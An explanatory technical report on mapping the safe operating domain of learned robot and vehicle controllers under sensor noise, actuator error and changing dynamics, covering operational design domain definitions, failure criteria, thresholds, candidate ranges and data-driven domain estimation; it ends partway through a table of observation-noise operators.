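# Mapping the safe operating domain of a learned controller under sensor noise, actuator noise and changing dynamics

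## What an operating domain means for a learned controller

A learned controller is a neural network that turns sensor readings into commands for a machine such as a drone, a road vehicle or a robot arm. Engineers train it on data instead of writing its rules by hand, and much of that training happens in simulators, where the sensors are often exact and the physics never changes. Real sensors are noisy, real motors deliver a little more or less than the command, and real machines wear out or carry unknown loads. The safe operating domain of a learned controller is the set of conditions in which it still meets its safety and performance requirements. A map of that domain shows how much noise, actuator error and physical change the controller tolerates before it fails too often.

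The people who need such a map often have no other way to judge the controller. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes vendors who protect their intellectual property by delivering a controller as a sealed program or a remote service. The customer can only send it observations and receive its actions. One example is the mobile phone network, where operators buy equipment from several vendors and learned controllers may come to set antenna tilt and transmission power.

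### The control loop and its three sources of error

At any moment the machine has a state. For a drone this is its position, speed, tilt and rate of rotation. Sensors convert the state into an observation. The policy, which is the learned function under test, converts the observation into an action, for instance four motor commands. The motors carry out the action, the drone moves, and the cycle starts again from the new state. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a review that joins control theory with machine learning, write the physical part of this loop as one equation, in which the next state depends on the current state, the command and a random disturbance such as a gust of wind. Adding the sensors and actuators gives four steps:

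$$o_k = g(x_k), \qquad a_k = \pi(o_k), \qquad u_k = h(a_k), \qquad x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k)$$

Here $x_k$ is the state at step $k$, $o_k$ the observation, $\pi$ the policy, $a_k$ the action it commands, $u_k$ the action the machine carries out, and $w_k$ the random disturbance. If the sensors and actuators were perfect, $g$ would return the true state and $h$ would return the command unchanged.

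Perceptual noise enters at $g$. If a drone hovers in the right place but its position reading is two metres off, the policy corrects an error that does not exist. GS and colleagues point out that this noise also breaks the Markov property, which much of the theory assumes, because the policy no longer receives all the information that bears on what happens next. Actuation noise enters at $h$, when the policy commands the right thrust but the motor produces a different one. Dynamics drift changes $f$. For example, the motors may deliver the commanded thrust, but the drone climbs more slowly because it carries a heavier parcel. Brunke and colleagues give a payload with an unknown distribution of mass as a typical case. Latency, the delay between sensing, deciding and acting, enters the same loop, because the machine carries out an action that the policy computed for an earlier state.

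The distinction between actuation noise and dynamics drift is partly a matter of convention. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning (2026)* defines the action as the policy's command before any noise. Under this definition, actuator noise and changes in the physics both alter the probability of the next state given the current state and action, whereas observation noise alters the probability of an observation given the state. An evaluator can therefore record a worn propeller that yields less thrust as either an actuator error or a change in dynamics, as long as they pick one and do not count the same wear twice.

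Engineers produce policies in two main ways. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy's parameters by trial and error, using rewards or penalties for the effects of its actions in an environment. Imitation learning uses recordings of a human or an existing controller to train a policy to reproduce the recorded action for each observation. The policies that GS and colleagues tested were small networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, each trained by reinforcement learning over ten million interactions with a simulator. Both methods fit the policy to the situations that occurred during training, and neither establishes how far beyond those situations it will keep working.

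### Two definitions of the operational design domain

A machine's intended range of conditions is usually called its operational design domain (ODD), a term that comes from road vehicles. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, was first published in 2014. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body BSI, reproduces the 2018 edition's definition of an ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one of its features, is "specifically designed to function". These conditions include weather, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and the required presence or absence of certain traffic or road features.

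The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adapted this wording in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024). It distinguishes the *operational domain* of the whole system from the *operational design domain* (ODD) of what EASA calls the AI/ML constituent, meaning the learned model together with the hardware and software that prepare its inputs and process its outputs. EASA also made the definition more quantitative. An ODD lists the range and distribution of each operating parameter, and it records any dependence of one parameter's permitted range on another's value.

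Those additions help anyone testing against the definition, but they leave much unspecified. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation (2026)* begins by objecting that EASA's approach depends on these domains, yet developers get no further guidance on how to define them. Issue 02 also excludes reinforcement learning. In June 2026, EASA (2026) published a proposed Issue 03 that includes it, and took comments until August.

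Another mismatch is that the restrictions in J3016, the road definition, mostly concern the world outside the vehicle, whereas sensor noise and actuator error arise inside the machine. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) lists *system health* parameters alongside environmental ones (temperature, wind, dust) and operational ones (altitude, speed, angle of attack). System health parameters specify whether the system must cope with deterioration over time, a failed sensor or a damaged control surface. A noise level or a loss of thrust fits in this category.

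### Declared and demonstrated domains

Both official definitions describe the conditions the designers built the system for. A developer can write down this declared domain before running any tests. The demonstrated domain is the set of conditions in which tests or proofs support the claim that the system meets its requirement. Using "ODD" for both causes much confusion. GS and colleagues, for example, use it for the noise levels at which their policies passed a statistical test, so their ODD is a demonstrated domain.

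EASA (2026), in a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific civil aviation authorities, asks for evidence that a system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". In *Defining the operating environment*, University of York guidance on assuring automated vehicles, Hawkins says the developer must first define the limits of the vehicle's operating domain explicitly. A limit may be needed because low sunlight blinds the cameras, for instance, or because ice lengthens the stopping distance. The developer must then show that the vehicle operates safely within the limits, detects when it is outside them, and reaches a safe state when that happens. If the developer cannot show this, Hawkins says to restrict the domain further.

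A declared domain can also be too narrow for how the machine is used. Kaakai and colleagues give the example of a learned component for aircraft take-off, specified for speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. Unless the specification excludes them, the actual operating domain reaches Mach 0.5, and the developers discover the missing requirement only once the component is in service. The example also has too little take-off data from below sea level to train on, so the model's own domain goes down only to zero feet.

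*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason not to treat the range of the training data as the demonstrated domain. It separates the ODD from the set of inputs on which a particular model is acceptably accurate, and it cites earlier work by Guerin and colleagues in which models failed on inputs that resembled their training data and succeeded on others that did not. Its example is a network that finds runways in camera images, so its sets contain images rather than noise levels or masses. The warning still applies to a learned controller, because a policy is also a network fitted to a sample.

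### The map as a set of conditions

A condition $c$ is one setting of everything that the evaluator varies, for example a sensor noise level of 0.05, an actuator noise level of 0.10, a mass 25% above normal and a delay of two time steps. Let $p(c)$ be the probability that an episode, one complete run of the controller, ends in failure under condition $c$. Let $p^*$ be the failure threshold, the highest failure probability that the requirement allows. Within a candidate range $C$, the safe domain is

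$$S = \{\, c \in C : p(c) \le p^* \,\}$$

and its boundary consists of the conditions where $p(c) = p^*$. What counts as failure and how large $p^*$ may be are choices that the evaluator makes before testing.

The probability refers to whole episodes. Brunke and colleagues distinguish hard safety constraints, which must always hold, from probabilistic ones, which must hold with at least a given probability at each time step. If a controller stays within its limits with probability 0.999 at every step, and we assume for simplicity that the steps are independent, it completes only about 37% of thousand-step episodes without a violation.

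A coordinate of $c$ can be a fixed value or the width of a range. GS and colleagues used both with a simulated car. In one set of tests, they fixed mass and friction at 0.75, 1.00 or 1.25 times normal. In another, they drew new physical parameters for every episode from a range around normal and varied the width of that range. Passing the second kind of test means that failures are rare on average over the range, but a car with a particular mass within that range could still fail much more often than $p^*$.

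The set $S$ depends on the policy and the machine, and nobody observes it directly. Testers run a finite number of episodes, so they can place a condition in the demonstrated domain only when an upper confidence bound on $p(c)$ lies below $p^*$. For example, one of the car policies in *CORE-RL* failed in 4.6% of 10,000 episodes with no disturbance, which is below the 5% threshold, but GS and colleagues rejected it because the upper bound was 5.1%. The undisturbed condition may well belong to $S$ for that policy, but 10,000 episodes were not enough to demonstrate it.

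### Safe conditions and safe starting states

Control engineers have long worked with a different kind of safe set, the *region of attraction*, which contains the starting states from which a controlled machine settles at its target. Its axes are quantities such as angle and speed, and it holds for one fixed version of the physics. A domain map instead has noise levels, masses and delays as its axes, and each point summarizes many episodes from many starting states.

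A toy machine makes the link between the two exact. Its state is a single number $x$, the target is zero, and left alone the state grows by a factor $r$ at every step. The policy can push back by at most 1, and it pushes as hard as it needs to:

$$x_{k+1} = r\,x_k + u_k, \qquad |u_k| \le 1, \qquad r > 1$$

When the controller pushes at full strength, a distance $|x|$ from the target becomes $r|x| - 1$ one step later. The distance shrinks only if $|x| < 1/(r-1)$, so this inequality describes the region of attraction. With $r = 1.2$, the machine recovers from any start within 5 of the target. If the dynamics drift to $r = 1.5$, it recovers only from starts within 2.

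Suppose an episode fails when the state diverges instead of returning to zero, and the evaluator draws starting states uniformly between −3 and 3. At $r = 1.2$ no episode fails. At $r = 1.5$ every start more than 2 from zero fails, which is a third of them. With a failure-rate threshold of 5%, the safe domain extends to about $r = 1.35$. If the evaluator draws starts between −2 and 2 instead, the domain extends to about $r = 1.53$, although the policy and the machine are the same.

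In general, if $q(x_0, c)$ is the probability of failure from starting state $x_0$ under condition $c$, and $\rho$ is the distribution of starting states, then

$$p(c) = \mathbb{E}_{x_0 \sim \rho}\,[\,q(x_0, c)\,]$$

A map is therefore valid only for the distribution of starts used to make it, and a tester who chooses gentle starts gets a larger domain. The average failure rate can also hide which starts fail. On the boundary of the toy machine's domain, the 5% failure rate comes entirely from the outermost starts, which fail every time, while the rest never fail. With sensor and actuator noise, starts near the edge between these two groups fail on some runs and succeed on others, but the failures may still cluster there.

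### Why a good nominal score does not reveal the domain

The nominal condition, with no added noise and unaltered dynamics, is a single point on the map. Suppose the toy machine, again with starts between −3 and 3, has a weaker policy that never pushes harder than 0.7. At the nominal $r = 1.2$ this policy recovers from anywhere within 3.5 of the target, so it scores 100%, as the first policy does, and running more episodes there would not distinguish the two. But the weaker policy's failure rate passes 5% at about $r = 1.25$, compared with 1.35 for the first policy.

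GS and colleagues trained four policies to control a simulated point robot that must reach a goal without accumulating too much safety cost. Two policies used the standard reinforcement learning algorithms PPO and TRPO, and two used Lagrangian versions of these algorithms, which add an adjustable penalty for unsafe behaviour. They measured failure rates over 10,000 episodes per condition, with Gaussian noise scaled to the range of each signal.

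| Policy | Nominal | Actuation noise 0.10 | Actuation and perceptual noise 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.029 | 0.030 | 0.682 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.078 | 0.081 | 0.787 |
| PPO | 0.106 | 0.104 | 0.479 |
| TRPO | 0.123 | 0.118 | 0.379 |

Actuation noise alone hardly affected any of the four policies. With sensor noise added, all four failed often, and the policy with the worst nominal score became the best. The two policies with safety penalties, which had led in the nominal condition, did worse than both of the others.

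The reversal happens far outside any acceptable domain, since even the best policy there fails in more than a third of episodes. At a threshold of 5%, TRPO-Lagrangian is still the only one of the four that passes in any of these conditions, so a buyer who chose by nominal score would have picked the right policy but badly misjudged how noisy sensors would affect it. GS and colleagues trained only one policy per algorithm, with one random seed, so the table compares four particular networks, and retraining with the same algorithms might change the ranking.

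## Fixing the requirement and the candidate range before testing

Before the first test, the evaluator should write down three choices that the safe domain depends on: what counts as a failed episode, the failure threshold $p^*$, and the candidate range $C$ that the tests cover. An evaluator who makes these choices after seeing the results can produce a favorable map for almost any controller, by reclassifying observed failures as acceptable or excluding the conditions that caused them.

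### When an episode counts as failed

A controller can fail by not doing its job or by doing it dangerously, and measuring only one of these gives a misleading score. A drone that never takes off never hits a building. GS and colleagues count an episode as failed if either thing happens. With $\tau$ for the complete episode,

$$F(\tau) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the task is not done, or if } \sum_k \text{cost}(x_k, a_k) > d \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

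The evaluator assigns a cost to each time step and sets the cost budget $d$, the maximum total cost allowed in one episode. The evaluator also defines what counts as completing the task. For a delivery drone, this could be landing within half a metre of the pad in under two minutes. Suppose each second within a metre of a building adds one unit of cost and $d$ is 3. A flight then fails if it lands on time but spends four seconds beside a wall, or if it stays clear of walls but takes three minutes to land.

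In October 2026, GS and colleagues at IIT Madras and Ericsson tried this definition on three tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning. Two of the tasks use the point robot and the car described earlier. The third uses a four-legged "ant" that must move fast without exceeding a speed limit, and each time step above the limit adds one unit of cost. For each task, they trained one policy with each of the four algorithms compared earlier, then froze the policies and treated them as black boxes. They ran 10,000 episodes per condition and set $d = 100$, $p^* = 0.05$ and a confidence level of 90%. The table gives their nominal results for the ant and the car.

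| Task | Policy | Task not done | Budget exceeded | Either | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | PPO | 15.6% | 97.5% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| Ant | PPO-Lagrangian | 1.6% | 79.7% | 80.9% | 81.8% |
| Ant | TRPO | 1.5% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Ant | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Car | PPO | 0.0% | 19.5% | 19.5% | 20.4% |
| Car | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.1% | 3.7% | 13.7% | 14.5% |
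| Car | TRPO | 0.0% | 19.7% | 19.7% | 20.6% |
| Car | TRPO-Lagrangian | 1.6% | 3.0% | 4.6% | 5.1% |

Plain TRPO on the ant breaks the safety limit in 99.8% of episodes, unsurprisingly, because it is trained without a safety penalty. It fails at the task in only 1.5% of episodes, so someone who checked only task performance would accept it. It represents a vendor who optimized something other than what the customer needs. GS and colleagues reject such a policy on its nominal results alone, although in their experiments they also tested every policy under noise. Training with a penalty doesn't guarantee safety either, since PPO-Lagrangian still exceeded the budget in four episodes out of five.

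The car shows the opposite problem. TRPO-Lagrangian would pass a 5% threshold on the task alone and on safety alone, with upper bounds of 2.0% and 3.4%. But of the 460 failed episodes, 164 missed the goal, 300 went over budget and only 4 did both, so the combined failure rate is nearly the sum of the two and narrowly fails the 5% threshold. A controller can pass two separate tests at 5% each and still fail almost 10% of the time.

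One kind of failure can also hide another. With sensor noise added, plain TRPO on the ant failed the task in 94% of 10,000 episodes but never exceeded the safety budget, presumably because the failed episodes ended too soon for much cost to build up.

### Choosing the cost budget

The verdict can depend heavily on the budget $d$. GS and colleagues recomputed their results for TRPO-Lagrangian at several budgets. The next table shows the upper bound on the failure probability at each budget, averaged over nine combinations of sensor and actuator noise limits. The size of the noise stays below these limits at every step.

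| Task | $d = 25$ | $d = 50$ | $d = 100$ | $d = 250$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.795 | 0.376 | 0.032 | 0.031 |
| Car | 0.464 | 0.220 | 0.052 | 0.023 |
| Point robot | 0.475 | 0.199 | 0.033 | 0.015 |

On the ant task, raising the budget $d$ from 25 to 100 lowers the mean bound over nine conditions from 0.795 to 0.032, with the same policy and the same noise. The bound falls because the policy's average cost per episode in these conditions is between about 30 and 49, which is above the first budget and far below the second. With a mean bound of 0.795, at most one of the nine conditions could have passed at $d = 25$. Seven passed at $d = 100$, although a reader who saw only the mean of 0.032 might assume that all nine did.

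GS and colleagues trained the two Lagrangian policies to a cost limit of 25 and judged them against a budget $d$ of 100. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because the training limit applies to the average cost over many episodes, whereas $d$ applies to each episode separately. A policy that averages 25 will go over 25 in many episodes. That is a reason to set the budget somewhat above the training limit, but it does not explain why the budget should be four times as high. TRPO-Lagrangian also slightly exceeded its training limit, averaging about 29 to 30 in the nominal condition of all three tasks.

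A better starting point is the harm that a unit of cost represents. On the ant task, the evaluator would ask how many time steps above the speed limit the machine, or the people around it, can tolerate in one run. If a single violation could injure someone, the budget $d$ should be zero. A very large budget leaves the safety half of the definition with no effect. The ant's mean bound does not change between $d = 250$ and $d = 1{,}500$, so every remaining failure in that range is a failure to do the task. The budget also has to match the episode length, because a run twice as long has twice as much time to accumulate cost.

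An evaluator who stores the total cost of every episode can compute the failure rate for any budget $d$ without extra runs. The verdict still depends on the budget written down in advance, and the results for other budgets show how sensitive it is to that choice.

### Choosing the failure threshold and the confidence level

The failure threshold $p^*$ is the highest failure probability the user accepts. The confidence level is how sure the evaluator must be, from a limited number of episodes, that the true failure probability is no higher than the upper bound. Raising the confidence level from 90% to 99% raises the upper bound without changing how safe any condition is, so more conditions near the boundary stay undemonstrated until the evaluator runs more episodes.

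*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) sets two requirements for a neural network that estimates a helicopter's weight at take-off. The average error on test data must stay below 3% of the maximum take-off weight. The average error over the whole operating domain must also be within 5% of the average error measured in the test, with a probability of at least 99%.

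Whether a 5% failure threshold is strict or lenient depends on what an episode represents. If an episode is a six-minute delivery flight, 5% means one failed flight in 20, or one failure every two hours of flight. Aviation engineers usually start with a tolerable rate of harm, then derive what each component must achieve.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, shows how to derive a limit on failure probability for the learned component of a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a no-entry sign. The system uses a camera and a neural network to detect the sign. Losing the warning is a failure of minor severity because the pilots are still watching, and aviation guidance allows such failures a probability of $10^{-3}$ per flight hour. An earlier safety assessment, which Pai adapts, divides this allowance among the parts of the system, giving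 the learned component a limit of $2 \times 10^{-4}$ per taxi operation.

This still has to become a requirement on the network, which processes one image at a time. The component looks at 12 images and reports a sign if it finds one in at least 6 of them, so it fails when it misses 7 or more. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability $q$, independently of the other images, the requirement is

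$$\sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, q^i (1-q)^{12-i} \;<\; 2 \times 10^{-4}$$

The two sides are equal at about $q = 0.124$, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin. With $q = 0.1$ the sum is about $5 \times 10^{-5}$, a quarter of the allowance. A network that misses the sign in one image out of ten is therefore good enough, provided the misses are independent. Independence is unlikely for consecutive images of the same sign, because whatever hides the sign in one image will often hide it in the next. In the worst case the network misses either all 12 images or none, and the component fails with probability 0.1, which is 500 times the allowance.

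The same arithmetic works for a controller. If the allowance is $10^{-3}$ failures per flight hour and an episode lasts six minutes, then $p^* = 10^{-4}$, or one failure in 10,000 episodes. Demonstrating a rate that low takes tens of thousands of episodes, so testers may be tempted to choose a higher threshold that their test budget can reach. This is legitimate if they report the threshold as a limit of the evidence, but the tolerable risk is still $10^{-4}$.

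In aviation, the allowed failure rate also falls as the consequences become more severe. The combined failure definition is weaker in this respect, because a single $p^*$ treats a late delivery and a collision the same. An evaluator can keep the combined rate as the overall test and add a second, much lower threshold for how often the controller exceeds the safety budget. Both rates can be estimated from the same episodes.

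### Drawing the candidate range with experts and a taxonomy

To define the candidate range, the evaluator lists every quantity that the tests will vary and sets limits for each. The limits should cover all the conditions the machine is likely to meet and extend some way past them, because a map on which every condition passes does not show where the boundary is. The evaluator can get the limits from experts, hardware measurements or records of past operation, and should ideally use all three.

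Experts usually define the operating domain early in a project, using a standard as a guide. For automated road vehicles, they can use ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, or PAS 1883, a British specification from 2020. Such standards provide a taxonomy, an ordered list of the kinds of conditions to consider, so experts do not have to think of them all themselves.

*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the taxonomy, which is the parameters and their ranges, from what it calls the ontology, which is the relations between parameters. For example, a car's smallest possible turning radius depends on its speed, and an aircraft's landing speed depends on the weather and visibility. Experts can often give a parameter's range straight away, but the relations are much harder to write down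 beforehand, especially when they involve something as complicated as weather.

An evaluator who starts from a taxonomy made for road vehicles has to add the system health parameters of Kaakai and colleagues, including noise levels and loss of thrust. They also recommend recording, where relevant, how often the values of each parameter occur. For example, two fleets of drones may both carry up to 2 kg, but if one nearly always flies empty and the other nearly always full, the same map has very different implications for their operators.

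A wrong limit is easier to discover than a missing parameter. Kaakai and colleagues use the term *novelty* for data that lie inside the domain according to every listed parameter but would lie outside it if the list were complete. Suppose the experts list payload mass but not how the payload is attached. A 1 kg parcel bolted to the frame and a 1 kg parcel swinging on a cable then count as the same condition on the map, although the second is much harder to fly. No number of test episodes with bolted parcels will reveal this. It therefore helps to ask the people who operate or repair the machine, as well as its designers, what has surprised them.

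### Measuring ranges on the hardware

Engineers can measure noise, actuator error and delay instead of guessing them. They can leave a drone standing still and record how far its position readings scatter. On a test stand, they can compare the thrust a motor delivers with the thrust commanded, and time how long the motor takes to respond to a change in the sensor reading.

These measurements also show whether the planned tests use realistic noise levels. GS and colleagues scale their noise to the range of each signal and test levels of 0, 0.05 and 0.10. For a position sensor with a range of 20 metres, a level of 0.05 means errors of about a metre. If the real sensor is typically off by 3 centimetres, its noise level is 0.0015, and the lowest non-zero test level is about 33 times that. A controller could fail at 0.05 and still be usable on that machine, but the grid would have no level between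 0 and 0.05 to show it.

A measurement describes one machine on one day, often a new machine in a warm laboratory. The candidate range has to cover the whole fleet over its working life, so the engineer should measure several units, including a worn one, and allow a margin for further ageing. Data sheets can fill some gaps, but a listed range may cover the values a sensor can report when the evaluator needs the size of its errors. For example, Valot and colleagues give sensor ranges of 0 to 90 metres per second for speed and 0 to 6,000 metres for altitude.

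### Why a box of limits admits too much

The simplest way to derive a domain from data is to find the lowest and highest value of each parameter, which together form a box. Valot and colleagues define the domain of their weight estimator this way, with a lower and an upper limit for each of 14 flight parameters, such as speed, altitude and engine power. They may narrow the limits where they have too little data or the model performs badly, and a separate function marks the estimate as invalid when the inputs fall outside the domain.

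After testing, it is sensible to narrow the declared domain to leave out conditions where the model performs badly, which brings it closer to the demonstrated domain. Narrowing the candidate range for the same reason before testing would exclude the failures that the tests should find.

A box also ignores relations between parameters. Consider a drone that can carry up to 2 kg and whose motors may lose up to 20% of their thrust through wear before the operator replaces them. A pre-flight check makes sure that the drone has enough thrust in reserve: for every 1% of thrust lost, the permitted payload falls by 0.1 kg. With $m$ for the payload in kilograms and $l$ for the loss in per cent, every flight satisfies

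$$m + 0.1\,l \le 2$$

The flight records contain payloads from 0 to 2 kg and losses from 0 to 20%, so the box has those limits. The combinations that occur fill only the triangle below the line, which is half of the box. On a grid of five payloads and five losses, 10 of the 25 conditions lie above the line. One of them is a full load on the weakest motors, which the check never allows. An evaluator who tests the whole box uses 40% of the episodes on conditions that never occur, and one who requires the controller to pass everywhere in the box may reject a good controller for crashing in them.

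Kaakai and colleagues illustrate the same problem with an aircraft's flight envelope, the set of permitted combinations of altitude and Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound). They draw the envelope as an irregular hexagon. A rectangle drawn around it has corners outside the envelope, which they call infeasible corner cases. Feasible corner cases lie at the corners of the envelope itself, and the model must handle them correctly.

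The evaluator can exclude an infeasible corner with a rule that involves two parameters, and the function that checks the helicopter's inputs uses such rules. But they should first find out why the combination never occurs. Testing a combination is pointless if it is physically impossible. In the drone example, however, only a pre-flight check keeps the corner empty. If the operator drops the check or a technician enters the wrong payload, the drone will fly there, so a few tests above the line are worthwhile.

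### Deriving a domain from recorded conditions

A person can draw the boundary of the domain by hand when there are two parameters, but with ten, nobody can see the shape of the data. In January 2026, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center first posted a method that builds the domain directly from recorded conditions. Each recorded condition counts as support for including the conditions near it.

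The method begins by setting some records aside for calibration and removing near-duplicates from the rest, so that a condition does not count for more because the machine happened to stay in it for an hour. Around each remaining record $c_i$ it places a *kernel*, a smooth bump that equals 1 at the record and falls towards 0 with distance:

$$\alpha_i(c) = \exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \frac{(c_j - c_{ij})^2}{\sigma_{ij}^2}\Big)$$

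Here $j$ runs over the parameters, and $\sigma_{ij}$ is the width of the bump around record $i$ in the direction of parameter $j$. The method then combines all the bumps into one value between 0 and 1, the *affinity* of a condition:

$$\alpha(c) = 1 - \prod_i \big(1 - \alpha_i(c)\big)$$

A condition belongs to the domain if its affinity reaches a threshold. Several weak contributions can combine to give a high affinity. For example, ten records that each contribute 0.2 give an affinity of $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 0.89.

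The widths depend on how densely the records lie. Let $\tilde d$ be the typical distance from a record to its nearest neighbour (the median), $d_{ij}$ the gap between record $i$ and its own nearest neighbour along parameter $j$, and $N$ the number of records. Apart from a small minimum value, the width is given by

$$\sigma_{ij}^2 = \ln N \cdot \tilde d^{\,2} \cdot \exp\big(-d_{ij}/\tilde d\,\big)$$

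With 1,000 records, a bump in a dense cluster is up to 2.6 typical gaps wide, enough to join with its neighbours. In a direction where the nearest neighbour is four typical gaps away, the bump is about a seventh as wide. A lone record is weak evidence about its surroundings, so the method treats very little of the area around it as supported.

If the user has a list of conditions that lie outside the domain, the method checks the affinity at each of them. Where the affinity is above a chosen limit, the method shrinks the bump that contributes most to it, and repeats this until the affinity at every listed condition is below the limit. The user then chooses what share of genuine conditions the domain may wrongly exclude, say 10%, and the method sets the membership threshold to match, using the calibration records it put aside at the start. The 10% holds for future records only if they come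 from the same mix of conditions as the calibration records.

Christensen and colleagues first tested the method on artificial domains whose true shape they knew. In one series of Monte Carlo tests, the true domain was a square with one corner cut off by a slanting line. They drew between 3 and 10,000 records from it at random, built a domain from them, and tested it on 100,000 random points from a square twice as wide. They measured *precision*, the share of accepted points that belong to the true domain, and *recall*, the share of points in the true domain that the method accepts. A score combining the two, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.73 with 5 records to 0.95 with 50 and 0.999 with 10,000.

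Because that series used fixed widths, overlapping bumps pushed the edge of the estimated domain further beyond the true edge as the number of records grew. The overshoot eventually reached 3.4 units on a square 10 units wide. The adaptive widths described above reduced it to 0.1 units.

The adaptive version also handled awkward shapes. For a domain made of two separate discs, Christensen and colleagues compared it with the *convex hull*, the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around all the records. They scored each estimate by dividing the area it shared with the true domain by the total area the two covered. The kernel method scored 0.86 and the hull 0.49, because the hull includes the empty space between the discs. Standard statistical methods for outlining a cloud of points did about as well as the kernels in two dimensions. In five dimensions, with 1,000 records and a membership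 threshold of 0.5, the kernel method wrongly accepted 86% of the points outside the true domain. The calibrated threshold is much closer to 1 and largely avoids this error, so a user should not replace it with a round number.

Christensen and colleagues' real-world case is a system that advises pilots how to avoid colliding with another aircraft. Its vertical part tells the pilot to climb or descend, and its horizontal part tells the pilot to turn. They used 622,110 recorded situations for the vertical part and 385,925 for the horizontal part. Experts had already specified the domain of each part, so they could compare their estimates with the specified domains. Precision stayed above 0.99, so almost everything inside the estimated domain was also inside the specified one. At the calibrated threshold, recall was only 0.59 for the vertical part and 0.46 for the horizontal part, because the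 recorded situations did not cover large regions of the specified domain and so provided no basis for including them.

In a separate experiment, Christensen and colleagues removed from the vertical data a block of situations in which the aircraft had little height between them and at most eight seconds left before they passed each other. The convex hull wrongly included 55% of the points in the removed block. The kernels included 4.2%, which fell to 0.55% after the researchers listed the removed records as lying outside.

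### Past operation and safe operation

A domain built from records covers the conditions in which a machine has operated, which Christensen and colleagues explicitly distinguish from the conditions in which it is safe. The domain includes any dangerous condition that appears in the records and excludes harmless ones that never occurred. They regard the result as one piece of evidence in a larger safety argument.

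Another reason for caution with a learned controller is that the records usually come from a different controller. Suppose human pilots have flown a fleet of drones for two years in winds of up to 12 metres per second. The records show that skilled people can fly in such winds, but a new policy may lose control at 8. The records also leave out conditions the pilots avoided. If they refused to fly with a heavy parcel in gusty weather, that combination is missing, even though a dispatcher who books flights automatically may soon order it. The pilots' belief that it was dangerous is a good reason to test it.

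Records also leave out much of what an evaluator wants to vary. A flight log contains the position that the sensor reported, but an evaluator can't recover the sensor's error unless a second, more accurate instrument was also running. Noise levels and delays therefore still have to be measured separately. Recorded data are most useful for quantities that the machine or its operator logs directly, such as payload, temperature and wind, and for how these vary together.

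The evaluator can start with the recorded domain, which the tests must cover, and extend it to form the candidate range. They add combinations that experts consider possible but that the records lack, and widen each limit until some conditions are harsh enough to make failure likely.

### When the training range is known and when it is withheld

Developers often vary the simulator's mass, friction or noise during training so that the policy learns to handle a range of values. If the evaluator knows this range, they should test inside it, at its limits and beyond. The tests inside the range should include values and combinations that training did not use, because passing only on familiar settings would show very little. A failure inside the range suggests a fault in the training or the policy, while a failure well outside it is expected and mainly helps to locate the boundary of the safe domain.

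The candidate range should cover the conditions of use, even where they go beyond the training range. If a developer trained the controller on payloads of up to 1 kg and the customer's parcels weigh up to 2 kg, the tests have to reach 2 kg. Asking the developer for the cost limit used in training can also save the evaluator from running 100,000 episodes, because a policy trained to a limit of 25 is likely to fail in every condition if the required limit is 10.

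A vendor who delivers a sealed controller may refuse to disclose any of this. The evaluator must then set the candidate range from the intended use alone, using the expert lists, measurements and records described above. The evaluator can still ask the vendor to declare an operating domain, since the declaration reveals little about how the policy works and lets the customer hold the vendor to it.

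Without the training range, the evaluator does not know how far from the nominal condition failures begin, and limits that are much too narrow or too wide waste most of the tests. A short pilot run can help. The evaluator starts at the nominal condition and increases one disturbance at a time in large steps, running a few dozen episodes at each step until failures become common. If the policy already fails at the nominal condition, there is no reason to go further. Otherwise, the results show roughly where to set the limits and how finely to divide the range. The evaluator then writes the range down and collects fresh episodes for the verdict, because reusing the pilot episodes would make conditions chosen for their good results look safer than they are. The range may grow after the pilot run, but it must still contain every condition that the intended use requires, including those in which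 the policy did badly.

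## Modelling sensor noise, actuator error and changed dynamics

The candidate range lists what the tests will vary and by how much. To run a test, the evaluator turns each entry into an operator, a rule that alters one part of the control loop: what the policy observes ($g$), how the motors carry out its command ($h$), or how the machine responds ($f$). Two toolkits supply ready-made operators for simulated robots. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first, and *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) extended it.

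The evaluator should score the true state, whatever the operator does. If a drone with a faulty position reading hits a wall, the episode has failed, even if the sensor places the drone two metres from the wall.

### Errors in what the policy observes

In the table, $I_k$ is a camera image, $K_w$ averages each pixel with its neighbours over a width $w$, and $\lambda$ is a brightness factor.

| Disturbance | What the policy receives | Typical cause |
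|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | $x_k + \varepsilon_k,\ \ \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$ | Electronic noise |
| Uniform noise | $x_k + \varepsilon_k,\ \ \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{U}(-b, b)$ | Rounding to a coarse scale |
| Constant bias | $x_k + \beta$, with the same $\beta$ all episode | Poor calibration |
| Dropout | $x_k$ with probability $1-q$, otherwise the last reading or zero | Loose connector, lost data |
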